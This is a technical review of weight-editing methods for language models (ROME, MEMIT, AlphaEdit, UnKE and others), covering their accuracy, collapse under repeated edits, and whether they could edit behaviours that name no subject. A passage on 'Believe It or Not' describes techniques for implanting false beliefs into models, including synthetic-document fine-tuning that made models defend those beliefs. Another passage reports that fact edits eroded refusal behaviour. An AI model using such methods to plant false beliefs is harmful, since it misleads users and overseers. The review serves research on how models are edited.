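MEMIT has to balance storing new facts against preserving old ones, and errors in the old facts build up over successive batches of edits. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposed to remove this trade-off by allowing changes only in directions that the old keys do not use.

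Let *K*<sub>0</sub> hold the keys of the knowledge to preserve, which in practice come from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. If a change multiplied by *K*<sub>0</sub> gives zero, *W* returns exactly what it did before for every one of those keys. To find such changes, AlphaEdit decomposes *K*<sub>0</sub>*K*<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much the old keys use it. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the method keeps the directions with values below 0.01. With these as the columns of Û, the projection matrix is

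$$P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^T, \qquad (W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0$$

The second relation would be exact if the eigenvalues really were zero. AlphaEdit then fits the new facts as MEMIT does, but uses only the projected change. It adds a penalty on the size of the change, and another on disturbing the keys *K*<sub>p</sub> from earlier edits. The final update is

$$\Delta_{AlphaEdit} = RK_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I)^{-1}$$

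In the two-coordinate example, suppose the cutoff removes the common first coordinate, so *P* = diag(0, 1). For a first edit, the subject's key and the paraphrase each receive 90% of the intended change, and the ordinary prompt receives none of it. A developer can compute *P* once and reuse it for any later edit.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in successive batches of 100. The table gives scores in percent for two of their three models.

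| Model | Method | Prompts used for the edits | Paraphrases | Neighboring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 57.5 | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
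| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT is large on Llama 3. On GPT-J it is modest, except on prompts about neighboring subjects, where it is larger. Llama 3 performed as well on six general language tasks after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits as it did before editing, whereas the other editors had brought its scores close to zero by 2,000 edits.

Even so, the score for neighboring subjects on Llama 3 fell by more than 20 points. The projection is meant to leave preserved knowledge unchanged, but this is guaranteed only for the sampled keys, and a neighbor's key can share the unusual directions that the edit uses. In the example, a neighbor with the key (10, 1) would receive 30% of the change. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) also notes that a finite sample of keys gives only an approximate projection, so part of each edit still affects preserved knowledge, and these effects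 accumulate.

It is also unclear whether the projection is what protects the model. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, examined *P* for Llama 3 at AlphaEdit's default settings and found it almost equal to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, because only a few dozen directions exceeded the cutoff. Turning the projection off barely changed the scores across most of the settings they tried, while changing the penalty on the size of the update had large effects on all three scores. A stricter cutoff protected neighbors better but made the edits much less successful, because it also removed information the edits needed. AlphaEdit seems to work mostly because it keeps its changes small.

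Yang and colleagues also compared the editors on three newer models, again applying edits one after another. AlphaEdit scored above 99% on the edited CounterFact prompts in all three models. On paraphrases, it scored 90% for Llama 3 8B, 76% for Olmo-3-7B and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. MEMIT scored between 48% and 71% on the edited prompts, and ROME scored below 40%.

### Damage from repeated edits

Keeping a model up to date requires repeated edits, and each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have changed. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that with both ROME and MEMIT, scores on neighboring subjects declined steadily as edits accumulated. It also found that a single ROME edit could break a model, which then performed no tasks and just repeated a word.

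A bug in the published code caused much of the sudden collapse. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Rebuilding ROME* that the code used the averaged key in some parts of the formula and the key from the plain prompt in others. The denominator is always positive if the formula uses one key throughout, but mixing two different keys can bring it close to zero, which makes the update enormous. In the two-coordinate example, if the plain prompt had the key (10, −0.3), the denominator would be 0.1 instead of 10.

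After 5,000 edits to GPT-J, made one at a time, the original code scored 62.4% on the edited prompts and the corrected code scored 97.9%. The score on neighboring subjects rose only from 52.1% to 59.5%, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledged that general performance still declines after many edits.

One likely cause of the gradual damage is that the edited matrices keep growing. Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, made 2,000 successive edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with four methods, including ROME and MEMIT. The norm of the edited matrices, a measure of their overall size, rose every time. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 2 also increased the norms, but all the matrices grew together. When only one or a few layers grow, the rest of the network receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. After 2,000 ROME edits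 to GPT-2 XL, the residual stream vectors at layer 40 were about half their original length. Simple classifiers that had identified a vector's layer almost perfectly began to confuse the layers.

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived a worst-case bound on the size of *W*. The bound grows in proportion to the number of edits if each update ignores earlier edits, and logarithmically if updates take earlier keys into account, as AlphaEdit's do. It does not grow with the number of edits if a single calculation covers them all. The results on Llama 3 8B fit this order. AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT, but both had failed after about 2,000 successive edits, while a single batch of 10,000 edits still worked.

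Liu and colleagues then derived a way to add facts one at a time and get the same matrix that a single batch would produce, by keeping a running total of the keys from all the edits so far. Apart from rounding errors, repeated editing therefore needn't do more damage than one large batch. However, MEMIT's original results showed that a single large batch still loses the model some accuracy on neighboring subjects.

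### A second look at AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit had the best record on successive edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments with the published code and obtained nearly the same scores. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored 99.3% on the edited CounterFact prompts, 93.4% on paraphrases and 69.0% on neighboring subjects.

The researchers couldn't reproduce the quality of the generated text. For Llama 3, a measure of how well the text fits the new fact was 3.4, compared with 32.4 in the original study, and much of the text was incoherent. Part of the problem was a function that generates text in batches. Replacing it appeared to fix the output of unedited models, but the output of edited models was still incoherent. The researchers couldn't determine whether the remaining problem comes from the code or the edits.

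AlphaEdit also failed on some newer models. After 2,000 edits, Qwen2.5-3B scored 99.8% on the edited prompts, but Gemma-2-2B scored 45.3% and Phi-3 48.9%, no better than guessing. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that differences in architecture are the likely cause, but they did not confirm this. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, which AlphaEdit's calculation doesn't account for, and Phi-3 combines matrices that other models keep separate.

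They then continued to 10,000 edits on four models that had handled 2,000 well. The scores on edited prompts, in percent, were:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

All four models were at chance level after 5,000 edits. The researchers don't know whether GPT-J's odd recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) likewise reports that AlphaEdit withstands more edits than other methods but that the model's general abilities eventually collapse.

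Llama 3 8B also lost other skills. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. After about 5,000 edits, it became much worse at telling which requests to refuse, as measured by XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. None of these edits was about refusal, so a long series of fact edits can change a behavior by accident, but this damage doesn't show that the edits can control the behavior.

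### When the model has to write its own answer

Standard tests often make editors look better than they are, because many use teacher forcing, which gives the model each correct word of the answer before it predicts the next. A model that gets the first word wrong can then still score well on the rest. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every method it tested did worse when the model had to continue from its own words, and that the weaker methods' scores fell the most.

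*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) used this more demanding kind of test, with another language model judging whether the answers had the right meaning. After a long series of edits to Llama 3.1 8B, most methods that change weights scored close to zero. The model edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 69% of the original questions and 56% of the paraphrases. It scored only 9% on questions that required using the new fact, for instance through an alias or a reversed relation.

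SCR, a simple method that looks up the new fact and puts it in the prompt, beat every weight editor. On a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it scored 90% on the original questions after successive edits, compared with 46% for AlphaEdit and 1% for ROME. Unlike weight editing, looking up facts makes the model slower to answer, but these results leave little reason to edit weights if the only goal is to supply current facts.

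Ren and colleagues also propose an explanation for the damage. A model's internal vectors vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. In layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest and smallest spreads differ by a factor of about 40 million. A modest edit can therefore be huge relative to the normal variation in a direction that varies little, and later layers may respond badly to it. Larger relative changes correlated with worse reliability for MEMIT (rank correlation −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but there was no significant correlation for AlphaEdit. The researchers call this explanation a falsifiable hypothesis and do not rule out weight editing under careful constraints.

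After 10 ROME edits, the reasoning model's average accuracy on mathematical problems had fallen by less than 3 points, but after 100 it was almost zero. AlphaEdit left accuracy nearly unchanged at 100 edits. An edited model could also start with the right next word and then return to the old fact as it reasoned through the question.

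## Whether an edited fact replaces stored knowledge or overrides it

An edited model that returns to the old fact halfway through its reasoning must still store that fact. Replacing a fact would remove the old answer and change whatever the model infers from it. If an edit only overrides the fact, the model gives the new answer on prompts like the one used for the edit, but the old answer can return when the prompt changes. This matters even more for dispositions, which by definition must hold across different prompts.

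### A mask that undoes many edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for the old facts by switching off some of the edited weights. They suspected that ROME and MEMIT rely on the same small set of weights whatever fact they insert. To test this, they trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that is multiplied entry by entry with the edited matrix to keep some weights and set the rest to zero.

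For ROME, they trained a single mask on 3,000 edited versions of the matrix, each with a different CounterFact edit. Training searched for a mask that kept the model's output close to that of the unedited model while meeting two conditions:

$$\log P(o_{\text{old}}) - \log P(o_{\text{new}}) \ge 3, \qquad \text{share of weights set to zero} \le 10\%$$

The first condition makes the old answer about 20 times as likely as the new one. Training penalized violations but did not prevent them, so a finished mask could exceed the 10% limit. For MEMIT, the researchers inserted 1,000 facts at once and masked one of the edited layers.

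A mask might fit only the edits it was trained on, so the held-out facts are the important test. Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer in under 2% of cases in five of the six settings, and in 7.2% in the other. The table shows the percentage of cases in which they preferred it with the mask.

| Method | Model | Weights set to zero | Training facts | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
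| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 83 | 82 |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 90 | 79 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 87 | 68 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 82 | 74 |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8 | 87 | 78 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 88 | 70 |

By a stricter measure, the model's top prediction matched the unedited model's for 60% to 78% of held-out facts. The ROME masks also recovered 77% of the old facts in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama for ten types of relation absent from training.

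It is not very surprising that the old facts survive, since ROME changes only one matrix and Hase and colleagues had already suggested that many layers could supply a fact. It is more surprising that the same weights matter for so many unrelated edits. Only 18% of the weights the mask removed were ones that ROME had changed a lot, so the mask doesn't just reverse the largest changes.

The researchers then kept the mask in place while making new edits with ROME, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that ROME needs these weights. However, more than a third of the edits still succeeded, and they don't report how much a random mask of the same size would have lowered the success rate. They leave AlphaEdit for future work.

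### Excess attention to the subject

Holmov and colleagues attribute their results to over-attention. They propose that the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal at the subject and that later attention layers draw on it too heavily, which keeps the old fact from reaching the output. As evidence, they estimated how much each layer adds to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer added 35 times as much to an inserted answer as it had to a true one before editing, and later attention layers also added much more than usual. The edited model gave inserted facts an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.045 for true facts in the original model. The mask removed most of the extra contribution from attention and left the later MLP layers largely unchanged.

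These measurements show what the attention layers add to the answer, but not which words those layers draw on. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had measured that directly in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*. They compared the weights that GPT-J's attention heads assign to earlier tokens, before and after ROME edits.

They used two tests in which the edited subject appears but the new answer would be wrong. In one, they asked the model about another property of the subject, such as the color of the Eiffel Tower. In the other, they stated the edited fact and then asked about a neighbor, such as the Louvre. In both, the wrong answer tended to be more likely when some attention heads gave much more weight to the subject's last token than they had before the edit (correlations of 0.53 and 0.55). Copying the original attention weights back into ten consecutive layers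 reduced the probability of the wrong answer by 54% in one test and 90% in the other.

Wang and colleagues then tried to prevent the problem. They added a penalty to the search for the new value, which applies to any head that gives the subject more weight than any head in that layer did before the edit. The results for ROME, in percent, were:

| Model | Version | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Other facts about the subject | Neighbors, after stating the edit |
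|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No edit | 20.9 | 17.7 | 79.7 | 62.0 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.6 | 11.9 | 30.4 |
| GPT-J | ROME with penalty | 99.8 | 96.4 | 27.8 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | No edit | 9.4 | 9.5 | 92.7 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 99.9 | 99.5 | 29.4 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME with penalty | 99.8 | 96.9 | 47.7 | 58.5 |

A single edit damaged most of GPT-J's answers about other properties of the same subject. CounterFact's neighborhood score doesn't detect this damage because its prompts don't mention the edited subject.

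The results with the penalty also count against the claim that over-attention makes edits succeed. If that were true, reducing over-attention should make the edits fail, but they lost only about three points on paraphrases. The penalty still allows each head to give the subject as much attention as the strongest head did before, so the new answer may reach the output by the same route as an ordinary fact. Over-attention therefore explains why edits spread to the wrong questions better than it explains why they work. In either case, the later layers have to read something at the subject's position.

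### Negated prompts and true-or-false questions

If an edit mainly links a name to a new answer, the words between them should matter little. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* tests this with nine editing methods and four datasets, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. One test adds "not" to the prompt, as in the example of Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, and counts how often the model still gives the inserted answer. Another states the new fact and asks the model whether it is true. The table shows results for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B, in percent, where lower is better for negated prompts.

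| Dataset | New answer to the original prompt | New answer to the negated prompt | New fact judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 76.5 |
| ZsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 70.9 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 33.5 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 65.8 |

The study also reversed the procedure by using AlphaEdit to insert Multi-CounterFact statements of the form "is not English". The model then answered "English" to the ordinary prompt 83% of the time. The word "not" had little effect whether it appeared in the edit or in the test prompt.

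Wiki-Counterfact is an exception to the complete collapse that the paper describes on all four datasets. On that dataset, Llama 3 gave the inserted answer to fewer than 9% of negated prompts after editing with any of the nine methods. AlphaEdit succeeded only partially, because the inserted answer was still more probable than the old one in 78% of those cases. The study has no baseline for how often unedited models complete a negated prompt with the answer they treat as true, so some of the failures may reflect a general difficulty with negation and have little to do with editing.

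The true-or-false results are less prone to this problem because the study excluded statements that the model judged true both before and after the edit. These results vary widely between models. After AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5 7B gave the new answer to 86.0% of the original Multi-CounterFact prompts but judged only 31.2% of the new facts true.

Old answers can also return when something in the prompt brings them up. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed a Wikipedia summary of the old answer before the prompt. Llama 3 8B, edited with AlphaEdit, then gave the old answer in 72.5% of cases, though it had scored 100% on the plain prompts. The researchers chose prompts that had already made models edited with other methods revert, so this figure doesn't estimate how often edits fail. The old answer also appears in the added text, so the model could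 be copying it instead of recalling it. When the researchers switched off the later attention heads that contributed most to the old answer, its probability in ROME-edited models fell from 57% to 36%. So later attention layers can bring back the old answer as well as promote the new one.

### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether implanted facts behave like those a model learns in ordinary training, a property they call belief depth. They implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than the models used in most editing studies. The facts ranged from plausible news stories to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

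For each fact, they wrote a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it was true, and implanted it in three ways:

- **Weight editing:** They split the description into single-sentence claims and inserted these with AlphaEdit.
- **Prompting:** They had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the most effective one.
- **Synthetic documents:** They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents consistent with the fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

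One of the false facts was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. A model that had really absorbed the fact would account for the higher temperature in all three tasks.

They also tested whether the model would keep asserting the implanted fact when challenged. They told it that its recent training had included something false and to answer from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that stated the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Finally, they trained classifiers on the model's activations for ordinary true and false statements, then applied those classifiers to the implanted claims.

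AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout. It often inserted one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief. Prompted models used the facts in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. Models trained on documents used most of the facts and defended them, sometimes trying to persuade the opposing model. The classifiers usually labeled the claims implanted in these models true and the real facts false.

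Document training was less reliable for the most implausible facts. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text about it. Even a deep belief can fall short on selectivity, because document training also made models somewhat more likely to bring up the implanted subject where it wasn't relevant. The ordinary web texts and a special tag at the start of each training document reduced this effect.

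The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it links short subjects to short objects and was never designed for stories. Slocum and colleagues tried inserting many rewordings of each claim, but this didn't consistently improve the results. A short claim such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't give the model enough context to connect it with the other claims. In a longer claim, the key also contains information about everything earlier in the sentence, so the edit is no longer specific to the subject. These results are weak evidence about whether AlphaEdit can edit a simple fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, but they suggest that it may work poorly for behaviors, which are even harder to express as short facts.

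The small size of the weight change probably matters less than the variety of the training documents. Document training still worked when the researchers restricted it to rank-one updates, although it then needed ten passes through the documents instead of one. (Such training usually adds an update to many matrices, so it isn't equivalent to a ROME edit.) With the total fixed at 40,000, more varied documents barely changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on the indirect tasks. A model can therefore answer direct questions about a fact correctly even when the fact has little effect on its other behavior.

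### Where the edits do hold

The main evidence for fact editing is that edits carry over to paraphrases. ROME scores 99.5% on paraphrases with Llama 3, which would be impossible if the edit depended on one exact sentence. The effect also persists in longer text. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) had Llama 2 7B write an article about each edited subject and used a trained classifier to rate, from 1 to 7, how well the article fit the new fact. The average was 2.2 without an edit, 4.7 with the new fact in the prompt, and 5.4 after either ROME or MEMIT. Articles about closely related subjects, such as the park next to the Eiffel Tower, also moved slightly toward the edit. But agreement with other true facts about the edited subject fell from 3.5 to 1.9 for ROME and 2.0 for MEMIT.

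These methods are better described as overriding a stored fact than replacing it. Edits do well on tests that name the subject and call for the new object. They do badly on tests that name the subject where the new object would be wrong, or that require the new fact without asking for it. A strong link from the subject's name to the new object would produce both results, so they are compatible. For ROME and MEMIT, the recovery of held-out facts adds direct evidence that the old knowledge is still there. The evidence for AlphaEdit comes only from its outputs, but it supports the same conclusion.

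An override can still be useful if it holds whenever it is needed. An override of a fact can do this because the later layers can use the altered signal wherever the subject's name appears. A tendency to give way to an insistent user isn't tied to any name. If a successful edit depends on making the subject's tokens dominate the answer, it can't work on a behavior that has no subject.

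## Why the methods need a subject, and what happens without one

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit depend on the subject at three points. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's tokens, the edit's key comes from the subject's last token, and the edit mostly doesn't affect other prompts because that key is unusual. A prompt such as "No, that's wrong, I'm certain of it" contains no entity, so a researcher has to find a substitute at each point.

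Tracing is the easiest of these to do without. A researcher could add noise to the whole message, although this would hide the request along with whatever sets off the behavior. They could also skip tracing and try several layers, which works at least as well for facts.

The key is harder to replace. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains why editing methods for ordinary language models take it from the last token of the name. These models process text from left to right, so at "Eiffel" they have no information about "Tower", and the whole name first becomes available at its last token. When Meng and colleagues used earlier or later tokens for ROME, the edits carried over poorly to other wordings, affected other subjects, or both. Diffusion language models can use text in both directions, and in one such model, LLaDA-8B, every token of the name carried a usable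 key, but the prompt still had to contain a name.

ROME also uses the subject when it searches for the new value, by penalizing changes to the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a". The equivalent prompt for a user's objection would be "No, that's wrong is a", which is meaningless.

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues still listed editing that doesn't center on subjects as future work. Some researchers work around the problem by searching more carefully for a subject. *PersonaEdit* (2026), which adapts models to individual users, has another language model pick a subject out of each question. The instructions require a continuous, uniquely identifiable phrase and forbid pronouns such as "I" and "you", so no phrase in "No, that's wrong, I'm certain of it" would qualify.

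### Moving the edit to the end of the question

In *Everything Is Editable*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested how much ROME and MEMIT rely on the subject's position. They edited facts from KEBench, a set of factual questions, and took the key either from the subject's last token, as usual, or from the last token of the question. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | Source of the key | Original question | Paraphrased question |
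|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | End of the subject | 77.9 | 68.4 |
| ROME | End of the question | 44.1 | 23.6 |
| MEMIT | End of the subject | 74.8 | 64.3 |
| MEMIT | End of the question | 37.6 | 27.1 |

Both methods lost a larger share of their accuracy on paraphrases than on the original questions. ROME kept a little over half of its accuracy on the originals but only about a third on paraphrases. This makes sense if the activations at the end of a question depend on the whole question's wording, whereas a name stays the same in a paraphrase.

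The fall on the original questions is more surprising, because ROME's formula forces the edited matrix to return the new value for the key it was given. The scores may have fallen because ROME averages the key over random prefixes, and the end of a question may vary more with the preceding text than a name does. The researchers give no scores for unrelated questions in this test, so it is unclear whether the misplaced edits also changed those answers.

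Each of these questions still names a subject, and attention can carry information about it to the last token. The test therefore no longer ties the edit to the entity, but it keeps the entity in the prompt. A prompt without any entity would presumably be even harder.

### Pronouns and unfamiliar names

Edits also weaken when the edit uses the subject's name but the question doesn't. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, edited facts in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and put a Wikipedia passage about the subject before each question. When they replaced the subject's name in the question with a pronoun, accuracy fell from 55.7% to 21.3% for ROME and from 81.2% to 39.6% for MEMIT. With IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, accuracy fell only from 93.2% to 83.5%, so the model could usually link the pronoun to the subject.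 As one remedy, the researchers suggest replacing the pronoun with the name before the question reaches the edited model.

They also tested what happens when a user doubts the new answer or objects to it. The smaller model then gave the new answer in 16.9% of cases when edited with ROME, 24.2% with MEMIT and 1.3% with IKE. The 13-billion-parameter version did better, at 44.8% with ROME and 58.7% with MEMIT. Changing a fact with these methods therefore doesn't reliably make a model defend it.

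A name can also be a poor key if the model knows nothing about it. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, used ROME to teach GPT-2 XL that a businessman runs a certain company, and then had it continue a sentence about what he is most famous for:

- **Familiar name, unfamiliar company:** After an edit that put Steve Jobs in charge of "State Powers", the model wrote about his ideas in the field of energy.
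- **Unfamiliar name, familiar company:** After an edit that put "Lawrence Palmer" in charge of Apple, it credited him with designing Macintosh computers.
- **Both unfamiliar:** After an edit that put Palmer in charge of State Powers, it wrote about a role in a television series.

Onoe and colleagues suggest that ROME works poorly when the model stores little about either the key or the value. Three samples are weak evidence, and the second shows that an unfamiliar name can work as a key if the new answer is familiar.

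They also tried to teach the model full definitions of entities that were newer than its training data. ROME edits raised the model's perplexity on related sentences, a measure of how badly it predicts the missing words, from 42.8 to above 100. Part of the problem was that they gave ROME one-word subjects, so a sentence about Hurricane Nana became an edit to "Hurricane", which could apply to any hurricane. The researchers consider this task outside ROME's scope. On a simpler multiple-choice test, ROME raised accuracy from 32.9% to 54.3%, while putting the definition in the prompt raised it to 64.1%.

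### UnKE: editing without looking for a subject

Deng and colleagues concluded that it was better not to look for a subject. Their method, UnKE ("unstructured knowledge editing"), always edits at the last token of the question. To compensate, it changes a whole transformer layer, including the attention weights, whereas ROME changes a single MLP matrix.

UnKE works in two steps. Gradient descent first looks for a change to the residual stream after layer 7, at the question's last token, that makes the layers above write the desired answer. The answer can be several sentences long. UnKE then trains layer 7 to produce this new state on its own. Write *h* for the layer's output before training, *h*′ for its output afterward, *n* for the position of the last token, and *h*<sub>\*</sub> for the state found in the first step. For a single edit, the training minimizes

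$$\sum_{\text{other texts}} \|h' - h\|^2 \;+\; \sum_{j<n} \|h'_j - h_j\|^2 \;+\; \|h'_n - h_*\|^2$$

The first term preserves the layer's output on unrelated texts, the second preserves it at the earlier tokens of the question, and the third installs the new state. This is ordinary gradient training with a carefully chosen target, so UnKE lies somewhere between ROME and fine-tuning.

On KEBench, UnKE answered 94.3% of the original questions and 86.4% of the paraphrases correctly, well above ROME and MEMIT even when those methods used the subject. But it preserved facts unrelated to the edit less well than ROME, scoring 90.4% to ROME's 96.8% on facts connected with the edited subject and 68.8% to 76.8% on facts connected with the object. On KnowEdit, a collection of editing datasets, however, UnKE preserved unrelated facts better than ROME on three sets of facts and worse on a fourth.

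The method also depends heavily on protecting the earlier tokens. In a test on longer answers, dropping the second term of the formula reduced the similarity between the model's answer and the target text from 99.6 to 21.2 out of 100. An edit that changes a whole layer can easily damage the model's representation of the question it is supposed to answer.

For the longer answers, Deng and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 1,000 questions, each with a paragraph of invented information as its answer. After an UnKE edit, Llama 2 reproduced the paragraph almost word for word. On ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the target text, UnKE scored 98.7 for original questions and 77.7 for paraphrases, compared with 45.1 and 39.1 for ROME. But UnKE scored only 42.5 on short questions about details in the same paragraph, while the model scored 94.6 with the paragraph in the prompt. Inserting 64 paragraphs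 at once reduced UnKE's ROUGE-L score on paraphrases to 60.5.

The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed, going from 29.8% to 29.7%. This is weak evidence that the model was undamaged, because guessing on the test's four-option questions scores about 25%, so the score had little room to fall.

UnKE shows that an editor can work without the subject's position, at least for facts. But more than 90% of the texts in the benchmark mention over five entities, so it doesn't show that an editor can work without any entity. The part of KnowEdit closest to a behavior is ConvSent, where an editor has to change a chatbot's sentiment toward a given topic, but even there the topic could act as a subject. UnKE scored 60.4% for edit success on ConvSent and ROME scored 45.8%, whereas both scored above 95% on all four sets of facts.

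### Other editors that don't ask for a subject

*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids searching for a subject or using gradients to search for a new value. It records the hidden state at the position of the answer, together with the gradient that would make the right answer more likely, and computes the weight change in one step. After 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B from a question-answering dataset, the model correctly answered 90.1% of the edited questions and 87.4% of the paraphrases. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 74.3% and 67.9%.

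The method still needs hidden states that differ from one prompt to the next. It rescales the states and gradients using running averages over past edits, and Gu and colleagues argue that this serves the same purpose as the matrix *C*, which ROME uses to discount whatever is common to most keys. Without the rescaling, average accuracy on edited questions fell from 84.5% to 36.2%. The questions come from factual datasets. In their own benchmark of two million edits, the researchers required every edited question to name its subject so that they could compare the method with older ones.

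Tests of free-text editors include prompts that may not need an entity, since a request for a poem or a proof doesn't have to name anything. *μKE* (2025) compares its method with *AnyEdit* (2025), another editor for long and varied texts, on mathematics, poetry, news, programming and chemistry. μKE did better in all five areas, and AnyEdit was noticeably weaker on poetry. However, the scores measure how closely the model reproduces one specified answer, so they can show that an edit taught the model a particular poem but not that it changed how the model writes poems.

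Reproducing the text doesn't guarantee that the model has the details right either. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) gives examples of models that answer simple questions wrongly after such edits. One model edited with μKE answered that Henry Feilden joined the local council at 35, although the inserted text gave his age as 25.

### What the formulas predict for an entity-free prompt

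The earlier two-coordinate example shows what could go wrong when a prompt contains no entity. In that example, *C* was diag(100, 1), the subject's key was (10, 3) and an ordinary prompt's key was (10, 0). A prompt without an entity might have a key of (10, 0.3), which is typical in both coordinates.

For ROME, multiplying this key by *C*<sup>−1</sup> gives (0.1, 0.3), and the denominator of the update is 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.09. The ordinary prompt has a numerator of 1, so it receives 1/1.09, or 92%, of the change, and the edit would affect almost everything the model does.

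AlphaEdit's projection removes the first coordinate, and its penalty on large updates adds 1 to the denominator. The prompt being edited therefore receives 0.09/(0.09 + 1), or 8%, of the requested change. The table compares the three methods, with MEMIT's weight λ set to 1.

| Method | Key used for the edit | Change at the edited prompt | Change at an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Subject (10, 3) | 100% | 10% |
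| ROME | Entity-free (10, 0.3) | 100% | 92% |
| MEMIT | Subject (10, 3) | 91% | 9% |
| MEMIT | Entity-free (10, 0.3) | 52% | 48% |
| AlphaEdit | Subject (10, 3) | 90% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | Entity-free (10, 0.3) | 8% | 0% |

When a prompt has an ordinary key, an edit that uses the common directions spreads everywhere, and an edit that avoids them has almost no effect. MEMIT has some of both problems. Asking for a larger change wouldn't help much. Making AlphaEdit's update 12 times as large would give the edited prompt roughly the intended change, but it would give a prompt with the key (10, 3) ten times that amount.

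This argument is based on the formulas and invented numbers, not on measurements. Real keys have thousands of coordinates, and a prompt that looks ordinary in most of them could still stand out in a few. Yang and colleagues also found that AlphaEdit's projection removes very few directions at the default settings, so in practice its edits might spread as ROME's do instead of fading.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, derive a more general version of the problem. They measure how strongly an edit with key *k*<sub>\*</sub> affects a prompt with key *k* by the similarity *k*<sup>T</sup>*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>\*</sub>, which is also the numerator in ROME's update. A successful edit has to meet two conditions:

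$$k_s^T C^{-1} k_* \ge \beta_{\min} \ \text{ for every key } k_s \text{ that should trigger the edit}$$

$$|k_o^T C^{-1} k_*| \le \beta_{\max} \ \text{ for every other key } k_o$$

The two limits depend on how much the edit must change the model's output and how much interference is tolerable. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that the edited layer reaches the output through a single attention layer. For a disposition, the first condition corresponds to breadth and the second to selectivity.

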